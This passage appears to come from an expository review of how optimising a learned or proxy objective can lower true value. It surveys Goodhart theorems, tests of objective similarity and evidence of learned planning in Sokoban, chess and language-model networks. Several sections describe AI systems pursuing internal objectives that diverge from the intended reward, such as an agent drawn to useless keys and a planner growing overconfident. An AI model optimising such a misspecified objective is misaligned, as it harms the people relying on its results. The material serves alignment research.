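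We now need only the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3.24 for 1,000 draws. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 4.86 for a million and 6.09 for a billion. Multiplying the expected maximum by 1.118 gives the average U of the model's pick, and multiplying that average by 0.8 gives the average V.

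| Options searched | Bits | U of the pick | V of the pick | Overestimate | V with an exact objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |
| 1 million | 20 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 4.86 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 6.81 | 5.45 | 1.36 | 6.09 |

This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. As the model optimises harder, V keeps rising, but the gap between the model's forecast and the V it achieves grows. The shortfall against a model with the right objective grows too, although V always stays at about 89% of what that model would achieve.

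Harder search still raises V on average when the errors are larger, though by less. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, twice that of V itself, the best of 1,000 options has an average V of 1.45 and the best of a million has an average of 2.17.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that, in the normal case, the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, though extremely slowly. These options are all good, but the low correlation makes U a poor guide to which of them is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this situation benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

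So optimising a wrong objective hard enough does not always make things worse. But the benign case may not describe a learned objective, because it requires the errors to be independent of V and very large errors to be extremely rare.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. City sizes and financial returns are common examples. When errors have a heavy tail and V doesn't, the gains from optimisation eventually vanish.

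An option can get an enormous internal score from a very high V, a very large error, or some of each. With normal distributions, extreme values of either are so rare that the score most likely comes from a combination of high V and large error. With heavy-tailed errors, it most likely comes from one extreme error on an option of ordinary value.

As an example, suppose V is still a standard normal, but the error is always at least 0.5 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.5/x)³. The standard deviation of this error is about 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 of the harmless error above. Its average is 0.75, but a constant shift does not change the ranking.

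| Share of options selected by U | Bits | Average V of the selected options |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 6 | 1.9 |
| 0.4% | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 7,500 | 13 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 8 million | 23 | 0.03 |

V rises for the first few bits, peaks, and then falls back to where it started. About one option in 8,000 has an error above 10, but V is almost never above 10, so a score above 10 is nearly always due to a large error.

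Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, building on work that Thomas and Kwa published in 2023. Suppose the error E and V are independent and V has a finite mean. If the error's tail is heavy in a slightly strengthened sense, and the tail of V is lighter by more than a linear factor, the average V of options with U above a threshold t tends to the overall average of V as t grows. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, this average instead grows without limit.

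"Catastrophic" here means that heavy optimisation does no better than none. Average V falls from its peak, but with independent errors it can't fall below its starting point. An option passes the threshold when E exceeds t − V, and the chance of this never falls as V rises, so selection never favours worse options over better ones. An AI system whose elaborate plans were only as good as random ones would still be a failure, and perhaps a dangerous one if random plans are bad.

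Between the thin and heavy cases, V can level off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed a V spread evenly between 0 and 1 with exponentially distributed errors. The exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning errors above 5 exceed 5 by the same amount on average as errors above 2 exceed 2. Raising the threshold beyond a certain point therefore changes nothing. With an average error of 0.1, V settles at about 0.90.

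If V also has a heavy tail, the outcome depends on whether V or the error has the heavier one. In one such case, where the errors were small but had the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the harmful effect started only after about 22 bits of selection, which is equivalent to choosing one option from roughly four million. Tests up to 20 bits would have shown no sign of it.

To learn which kind of tail real errors have, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and the one ambiguous case involved random strings. They also searched for unusual texts with extreme scores, but found none with scores high enough to produce the catastrophic effect. They caution that a more powerful search might find some, and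 that future sources of reward may be different.

Those measurements concern reward models outside the trained system. They are evidence about internal objectives only by analogy, because both are learned scores and may go wrong in similar ways. The theorem about selection applies to internal objectives too, because it requires only two quantities and a threshold. The main results in the same paper don't apply, because they concern a penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself during training, and a finished model choosing among plans need not contain such a penalty.

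Even the selection theorem treats search as drawing options at random and keeping those that score high. A good planner builds its options deliberately, so it might find the rare, extreme errors much sooner than random sampling would, or its habits might steer it away from the unusual options where they occur.

### Errors that depend on the option

Independence is the least plausible assumption here. Training corrects mistakes where it has data, so a learned objective is probably most wrong about unusual options, and these may well be better or worse than ordinary ones. In the fertiliser model, the error is x²/20, which is largest for the amounts that ruin the crop. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice, and that obvious ways of weakening the assumption make their theorems false.

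Dependence alone isn't fatal. Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out the case where V and E are jointly normal but correlated. Write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of E and c for their covariance. For high thresholds, the average V of the selected options is roughly the threshold multiplied by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Setting a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0 gives the 0.8 from before. If V varies more than the error, the result is positive for any covariance, so optimisation keeps helping.

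If the error varies more than V, the number can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so V falls by a quarter of a unit on average for every extra unit of U. But in a normal distribution the relationship is the same everywhere, so U and V would already be negatively correlated among ordinary options. A model with such an objective would do badly from the start, and training would have selected against it. For the problem to go undetected in training, U must track V among the options that come up there and stop tracking it near the highest values of U.

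El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the average V of the selected options falls without limit as the threshold rises. V is never positive, and very negative values are exponentially rare. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, so comparing average errors, or average squared errors, at different levels of V would not reveal a problem. The errors differ only in their tails, which are slightly heavier for worse options. As the threshold rises, the worst options therefore make up a growing share of those that pass.

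Majka and El-Mhamdi give a gentler example, where V is always positive and averages 1, and the error tends to be larger when V is smaller. Under strong selection, V approaches zero, its lower bound. They stress that, for a given threshold on U, V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which reverses the usual lesson about heavy tails. But this difference disappears when selection is measured in bits, because the share of options that pass the threshold shrinks at the same rate as V. Once selection is strong, each further bit roughly halves V, however heavy the tail is.

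The constructions show that errors that look harmless on average can cause unlimited harm, but not that learned objectives have such errors. For a learned objective to have them, the options with the largest errors would have to be bad as well as unfamiliar. This is plausible where good outcomes need several conditions to stay within a narrow range, as with crops or human bodies, because most extreme interventions do damage. Where almost any novel option is about as good as a familiar one, the errors would waste the model's optimisation without lowering V.

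Maier and colleagues think harm is the plausible default because the proxy leaves many dimensions unconstrained, and the discrepancy can grow along any of them. They say the same reasoning applies to the gap between a well-specified objective and its finite training data, which makes it relevant to an exact reward. But in their argument training selects among possible models, whereas in over-optimisation by a learned objective a finished model selects among plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's mathematics covers both, since their "proposals" can be strategic plans or the weights of a network. However, we can't infer anything about the tail of the errors across the plans a network considers from a heavy tail across the networks that training might produce. Maier and colleagues' argument is therefore only an analogy for over-optimisation by a learned objective.

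### Can a similarity test exclude harmful objectives?

Instead of describing typical errors, one could look for a test strict enough to exclude every harmful objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines three such tests. In its scenario, researchers train an agent until its value function is provably similar to the human one, then deploy it to optimise the world with ever-increasing power. This is close to the question here if we treat the human value function as the exact reward V and the agent's as U. The scenario transfers directly because U already belongs to the agent.

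They define an optimiser by what it does to probabilities. It takes a level of power k, a value function and a starting distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. Four conditions apply:

- at k = 0, the distribution stays as it was;
- more power never lowers the expected value of the target;
- as k grows without limit, the probability of falling short of any level below the target's maximum goes to zero;
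- the expected value of the target approaches that maximum.

The last two conditions are equivalent when values are bounded. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kU) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger k, like a larger number of bits, means a stronger concentration on high scores, but k is not itself a count of bits.

An agent's value function is catastrophic if every optimiser, from every starting distribution, drives the expected human value to its minimum in the limit. A weaker version requires only that the expected human value end up at or below some level η. The definition is demanding, because a value function does not meet it if even one optimiser avoids the bad outcome.

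The first test allows U and V to differ on a share β of a finite number of states. If no state is perfect (has a human value of 1), a catastrophic U can pass as soon as β allows one disagreement. The proof constructs such a U by giving the worst state a score of 1. If there are perfect states, a catastrophic U needs more disagreements, because it must score all of them wrongly and also rate the worst state too highly. With 100 states, nine of them perfect, the test excludes every catastrophic objective if it allows disagreement on fewer than 10 states.

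Cross and colleagues illustrate the first result with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states out of four. When the Boltzmann optimiser starts with all four equally likely, the expected human value falls from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50. With the correct values, it would be 0.87 at k = 10. A junction with 20 switches has about a million settings, and the test would have to guarantee agreement on all of them to rule out even one misjudged crash.

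Their second test is for a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. It requires that U and V differ by more than α with a probability below β. For any α and β above zero, some catastrophic U passes. One example is V with a spike added at its worst point, so thin that the test almost never samples it. A strong enough optimiser will concentrate on the spike. The 2ε result rules this out because it requires U and V to differ by at most α at every point, which limits the loss to 2α.

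In the third test, human value rises with each of several attributes, and the agent's value function rises with the same attributes but may trade them off differently. For example, a restaurant agent might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but weigh them wrongly. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where improving one attribute means giving up some of another. Cross and colleagues prove that some value function of this kind leads to a human value of η or less if and only if some point on the frontier has a human value that low.

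This test gives the most protection. It guarantees that the agent ends up on the frontier, and the worst possible outcome lies on the frontier only if the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape. Suppose the restaurant can achieve any non-negative amounts p and q with p² + q² ≤ 1, the correct value is 2p + q, and the agent maximises p + 2q. The agent ends up with a value of 1.79, when the best possible is 2.24. This 20% loss does not grow with further optimisation. Under the worst objective that passes the test, the agent would give up p entirely and end up with a value of 1.

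All three results concern whether a harmful objective exists among those that pass. Cross and colleagues say that this doesn't make such an objective likely. They call the spiked function not particularly natural, and expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce. The obvious choice is to favour simple functions, but a catastrophic objective can then be made as probable or improbable as one likes by changing the language used to measure simplicity.

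Training seems unlikely to produce a lone spike on the worst state in the world, but the railway and spike examples are just the easiest to prove things about. The fertiliser objective "more is better" is simpler than the true value function, has no spikes, and still goes badly wrong beyond the training range. A tendency towards simplicity therefore makes some harmful objectives less likely and others more likely.

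The scenario is more favourable than ordinary training in that the researchers can guarantee something about the agent's value function itself, and not only about its behaviour. If a test of the value function can let through a catastrophic objective, a test of behaviour can too.

### Does every wrong objective have a dangerous level?

People often say that a powerful enough optimiser with a slightly wrong goal will cause disaster. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, state the strongest version as a hypothesis, "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", according to which virtually any goal specification leads to human extinction if pursued to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true. A related post, *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, points out that the claim can mean two different things, depending on the order of its parts:

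- for every wrong objective, there is some level of optimisation at which it becomes dangerous;
- there is some level of optimisation at which every wrong objective is dangerous.

The same ambiguity affects over-optimisation in general, including the milder kind where results only get worse. Take a family of fertiliser problems with true value V(x) = x − x²/c, where the model always maximises U(x) = x. More fertiliser starts to do harm at x = c/2, and the crop is worth nothing at x = c. There is a dangerous amount for every c, but any fixed amount is safe if c is large enough. If each extra bit of search adds two units of fertiliser, as in the earlier example, the turning point comes after 5 bits when c = 20 and after 50 bits when c = 200.

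The second objective could be flawed and still never cause harm, because nobody ever builds a search that strong. The per-objective version can therefore be true even if there is no real danger. The version with a single level for all objectives would be far more alarming, because developers could cross that level without knowing which objective their model had learned.

Even the per-objective version is false without further conditions. If an objective's errors are independent and normal, more optimisation never lowers the average V, and if its errors are at most ε everywhere, the loss is never more than 2ε. A developer needs to know how much optimisation a particular objective can withstand. This takes several numbers, because further search stops helping before the model does worse than if it had not optimised at all. For the original fertiliser model, the first point is at 10 units and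 the second is at 20.

We can't calculate these numbers for a real network from the mathematics alone, because they depend on how large the errors are among the options the network would rank highest, and nobody has measured that for an internal objective. A developer with only the training results would know the behaviour up to 8 units, and on that evidence 20 and 200 are equally good guesses for c.

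## Do trained networks contain optimisers with objectives of their own?

The first premise of the over-optimisation argument is that the trained model searches. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had only theoretical reasons to expect ordinary training to produce such a model, and they expected this mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since found learned planning in several networks and traced much of the mechanism in one that plays a puzzle game, but it has been harder to show that these networks have objectives.

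### When search pays

In the toy formula from Hubinger and colleagues, (P − f(s)) / N + s, search helps more when there are more kinds of situation, N. Suppose the training budget P is 2,000 bits, and building s bits of search uses f(s) = 10s² of them. With 20 kinds of situation, training alone supplies 100 bits to each, and the best amount of search, one bit, raises this only to 100.5. With 200 kinds, training alone supplies 10 bits to each, and the best amount of search, 10 bits, raises this to 15, even though building it uses half the budget.

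Training can also favour search because search is compact. A list of every turn through a long maze takes many bits to write down, but a general path-finding procedure takes few. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a procedure that solves any maze, even if the training used only one.

Other conditions make search less likely to develop. A model doesn't need search to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, because a few simple rules are enough. A limit on computing time favours rules learned in advance, although a model that can store intermediate results between steps has more time to finish a search. Gradient descent must also reach the search algorithm through small improvements, and a partly formed one may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues left open how often training would overcome this obstacle.

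### A network that learned to plan

The best-studied case is a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area.

In 2019, Guez and others introduced a recurrent network for such games. The network carries an internal state from each step to the next, and its three layers run three times before every move. They trained it by trial and reward, without giving it a planner or a model of the game's rules. The reward is 10 for solving a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step.

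*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trained network that behaves as if it plans. Its solve rate rises by 4.7% if it sees the opening position ten times before it has to move. It also learns to pace in cycles in complex positions, which gives it extra time to compute. But a network that relied on a large collection of habits instead of planning might also benefit from more computation.

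Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To find the plans, they used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

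These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some routes changed after running into an obstacle. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

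A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal activity to remove the short route and suggest the start of the long one. When they edited the player's walking route, the network solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. When they edited the route for pushing a box, it did so in 56% to 81% of attempts. Edits based on random probes succeeded at most 34% of the time on average.

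### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler description of the plans and explains how the network constructs them. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, the numbers represent future moves. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means the player will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps, so the network can plan two different pushes from the same square at different times.

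To check this reading, the researchers reset groups of channels at each step, so the network had to recompute them from the current position. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while resetting the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The difference in group size doesn't explain the gap, because resetting a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The researchers also rewrote the values in the channels for box and player movements, and the player switched to the move they had chosen 88.1% of the time.

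A plan starts with short path segments next to the boxes, the targets and the player. Plan-extension kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square, then lengthen these segments, some forward from boxes and others backward from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same kernels carry back along any path that has hit one. This prunes the failed stretch and lets an alternative grow. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative numbers at a wall positive in one level, the network's plan went straight through the wall. In a test across 512 levels, the same change prevented pruning of the neighbouring part of the plan in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. The short-term figure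 is harder to interpret because negative numbers have other uses in those channels.

If two usable paths remain, a winner-takes-all step selects one. Channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so activity along a slightly stronger path soon shuts off activity along the weaker one. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active.

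The winner-takes-all structure appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points. All four developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of suppression. Gradient descent can therefore reach a planning algorithm early and repeatedly, at least in a recurrent network on this kind of puzzle. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

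The account of the algorithm is still incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels or explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. A seemingly irrelevant change, such as moving the player one square, sometimes alters which plan the network chooses.

### What the network's plans are scored by

The numbers in the path channels also work roughly like scores. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the winner-takes-all step favours the path with the higher numbers. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't encode plan length, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so one would expect a longer path to have a lower score.

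The network usually takes the shorter path anyway, because each application of a kernel extends a planned path by one square. A short path therefore normally connects a box to a target before a long one does, and it then suppresses the alternatives.

To separate the effect of a path's length from the effect of when it connected, the researchers built a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote most of both paths into the network's starting state, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which reached the target with stronger activity. When the researchers left the longer path three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. Its choice depended on how quickly and strongly a path connected, not on the path's length.

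Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a model's internal objective from its behavioural objective, which is the one an observer would infer from its actions. Someone watching this network would reasonably infer that it minimises steps, and ordinary play would rarely contradict that. The researchers who studied it had to write half-finished plans into its memory to show that its path scores do not favour shorter paths.

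Other parts of the network probably do contain information about length. Like the CoinRun agents, the network has a critic that predicts future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic counts active squares in the path channels. But the critic's prediction is an output that the winner-takes-all step doesn't use.

The researchers call the difference between the internal objective and the reward benign, and in this game it is. When paths start growing at the same time, connecting first is a good proxy for being short. Mistakes also lose little reward, since six extra pushes subtract 0.6 and solving the level earns 10. Plans still score higher internally for getting boxes onto targets, which earns most of the reward. The objective is wrong, but the error is small among the plans that the network ranks highest, so extra thinking time raises the solve rate instead of lowering it.

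### Is the Sokoban network an optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network is a learned optimiser, and therefore that learned optimisers that act in an environment exist. They find counterparts in the network to four parts of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of how actions change them, a rule for what to explore next and a value function for choosing among the results.

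The network clearly meets the search part of the strict definition, since it develops several candidate paths, abandons some and selects one. The definition also requires an explicit objective, for which the case is weaker. The same numbers represent both a path and its score, and the preference for short paths comes from the speed of the process. The winner-takes-all weights also differ between directions, which can decide a tie. The team's conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe the finding more cautiously than the paper does, as "sort of a value function". A post about the earlier work, *Pacing Outside the Box*, says it isn't clear that the network will behave as a utility maximiser.

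*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network from the same line of research, which can connect any two points in a maze by eliminating every dead end. The post calls this network technically a learned optimiser, but of limited use for studying more capable ones because it can pursue so few goals.

The Sokoban network seems to be an optimiser in a weak sense. It shows that gradient descent can produce search, but we can't learn much from it about what happens when a strong search pursues a bad objective, because getting boxes onto targets is a good objective in every Sokoban level, however hard the network searches.

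The network's search also fails on boards much larger than those in training, because the values in the path channels fade before a long path connects. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, the network could solve a family of zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide instead of 15. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40-by-40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and other activity became chaotic. These are failures of competence rather than over-optimisation, which requires a search that keeps working.

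### Look-ahead in chess networks

Hubinger and colleagues guessed that if a plain network could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero is a partial test of this. It combines a neural network with a search that its designers wrote, but the network also plays strongly without that search, choosing each move in a single pass.

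Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied puzzles with one clearly best line of play. They replaced the network's internal information about one square at a time with information from a slightly different position. The network's choice of first move depended unusually heavily on the square where the third move (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) would land. They also found a component that carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It considers more than one line of play, though how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

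This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. It is weaker evidence for an optimiser than the Sokoban work is, because a network can represent several lines of play without scoring them all by one objective and playing the best.

The look-ahead also doesn't always control the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the network's preferred move at each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but the final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles the network solves. The later layers had shifted towards safer play, while most of the correct moves involved sacrificing a piece. When they reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it found the right move in 71.7% of the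 forgotten puzzles.

The network learns to match the moves that the engine's designed search explores most. This target was sound in the forgotten puzzles, where the search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never came up in training, so the network applied a habit of safe play that usually works to positions where it doesn't. The network failed despite a correct training signal, but the fault is nearly the opposite of over-optimisation, because a habit overrode a search that had found the better move.

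The network also has a separate output that predicts who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. Finding a search algorithm or a sensible evaluation inside a network therefore doesn't establish that either one determines what the network does. The same kind of habit could restrain a model whose search optimised a bad objective, but more search can overcome it. The full engine finds the right move in these puzzles when the search its designers built runs for long enough.

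### Planning inside language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with one pass through the network for each token. The model could search within these passes, where an observer would not see the search, or in the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer.

The best-known example of planning within a network comes from rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" at the line break, before writing any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed one candidate there and inserted another, the second line ended differently. The same change at other positions had no effect.

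Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this into a stricter test, under which a model plans if it represents a future word and that representation causes the model both to write the word and to make the preceding text lead up to it. Being able to predict the word from the model's internal activity is not enough, because researchers could do the same with a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which needs no plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise separates information that a probe can read from information that shapes the output.

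In one task, Hanna and Ameisen had open models from the Qwen-3 family complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records, where choosing "an" over "a" depends on anticipating the word "accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters usually got this right, while the smallest ones always chose "a". Switching off the internal features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them fixed many errors.

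Longer plans were rare. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme, and the researchers could often change which rhyme it aimed for. But after such a change, the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. The larger models did sometimes prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Planning varies across other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits similar to those in Haiku. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, solves the same rhyming task by improvising. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task, and that models keep some information about correct continuations that they don't produce.

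Most of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so the results may understate what leading models do internally. The training method may also matter. In ordinary pre-training, a model is given the correct next word even after it makes a poor prediction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output creates more pressure to plan, because the model must continue from the words it has already written.

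### Search in written reasoning

On harder problems, much of a model's planning seems to happen in its written reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in that reasoning. One task was to count how often a digit appeared in a sequence and determine whether the total was odd or even. The probes did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when the probability they gave to the right answer jumped above 90%. On easier questions, early activity contained a rough indication of the answer but no precise plan.

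Language models can still over-optimise. A model that writes out ten plans, judges each and follows the one it rates highest is searching, even if no single pass through the network does so. This is best-of-N sampling with the model as its own judge, so it carries the same risk of choosing a plan that the judge has badly overrated. People can read the plans, which is an advantage over search inside the network, but the text may not reveal why the model preferred one plan to another.

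It is also unclear whether those judgements come from a stable objective. Training gave the Sokoban network the same goal on every level, but a language model gets much of its goal from the prompt and may get a different one minutes later. There is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

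Experiments by Arghal and colleagues show why this is difficult. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a useless key, with no door to open. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The behaviour resembles that of the agents that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. It could come from a learned objective that includes collecting keys, or from an association that changes individual moves without the model scoring any plans.

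The model's internal activity didn't show which of these explanations was right. Once the model had finished reasoning, probes could predict its next move about 66% of the time, but they got all of its first five moves right only about 7% of the time, against 0.1% by chance. The researchers could redirect the model only by editing its activity in every layer at once, so they couldn't locate a representation of the goal that controlled its choices.

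To show that a model has a stable objective, researchers would have to find one internal quantity that ranks options across unrelated tasks, and show that altering it changes the model's choices. The planning circuits found so far in Qwen-3 are evidence against such a quantity, because the model uses different mechanisms to choose an article and to complete a couplet. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that their Sokoban network is an optimiser, but they consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal. Establishing whether a model uses search might not settle this, because Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a model to have a coherent objective.

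## Has over-optimisation of a learned objective been measured?

Yes, but the clearest measurements come from systems whose designers wrote the search and trained only the score. A researcher gives a planner a learned score, lets it search for longer, and checks whether the results improve. These experiments don't test whether training would itself produce a search, as it did in the Sokoban network.

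Designed planners are also much easier to measure. Researchers can set the amount of search exactly, read off the result the planner predicts, carry out the plan and compare the actual result with the prediction. The difference is the planner's optimism.

### A robot that plans for too long

The most direct measurement uses a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that sees the maze from above and has to reach the place shown in a goal image. The planner uses a world model, a network trained on recorded movements to predict the result of a sequence of actions. The planner starts with random plans and adjusts them by gradient descent, for up to 90 steps, to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. It does this at three levels, each with its own timescale. The upper levels choose subgoals, and the lowest level chooses movements.

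Liu and colleagues saved 720 situations from the maze and compared plans after 0, 10, 30 and 90 search steps. They carried out the first few movements of each plan, resetting the simulator to the same state each time. The error in the table is the squared distance between where the robot ended up and its current subgoal, measured in the world model's representation of images.

| Search steps | Error when the robot carries out the plan |
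|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

Nearly all the real improvement came in the first 10 steps, but the predicted error kept falling and optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7. By step 90, the planner predicted an error of about 6.7, while the true error was 23.4.

The increase from 22.8 to 23.4 is small, and Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as a stall. The last 60 steps therefore did little or no damage on average, but they made the planner much more confident without improving its plans.

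### How a search step turns into optimism

Write C_true(a) for the error that plan a really produces, C_pred(a) for the error the model predicts, and ε(a) for the optimism. By definition,

C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a).

Gradient descent moves the plan in the direction −∇C_pred. Taking the gradient of both sides and reversing the signs gives the identity that Liu and colleagues use:

−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a).

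Each step therefore combines a push towards a better real result with a push towards more optimism, and the planner can compute only their sum. While a plan is poor, the push towards a better real result can easily be the larger of the two. As the plan approaches the best real result it can achieve, ∇C_true shrinks towards zero, and most of the remaining push is towards optimism.

The same identity gives the condition for actual harm. A small step of size η changes the true error by about

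−η(‖∇C_true‖² − ∇C_true · ∇ε).

The real result gets worse once ∇C_true · ∇ε exceeds ‖∇C_true‖². If the two gradients are at right angles, the result keeps improving, though part of each step is wasted.

In the fertiliser example, the model's estimate rises by exactly 1 with each extra unit. The true value changes at a rate of 1 − x/10 and the optimism at a rate of x/10. At x = 4, an extra unit adds about 0.6 of true value and 0.4 of optimism. At x = 10, it adds only optimism, and at x = 20 the true value falls by about 1 per unit while the optimism rises by 2.

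The identity depends on the error's slope, not its size. An error of 0.01 × sin(1000a) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Such an error would hardly matter to a planner that compares finished plans, but it could misdirect one that follows gradients at every step.

### The same model as a judge of plans

If this account is right, the world model should be better at comparing plans than at improving them. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 300 saved states and collected eight plans for each from three sources. Some were the winners of separate 90-step searches, and some were recorded action sequences that began in similar states. The rest came from a "proposer", a network trained on the recordings to suggest actions for a given goal. The researchers then carried out every plan.

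| Source of the eight plans | Correlation of predicted and real error | Model picks the best plan | Real error of the model's pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposer | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

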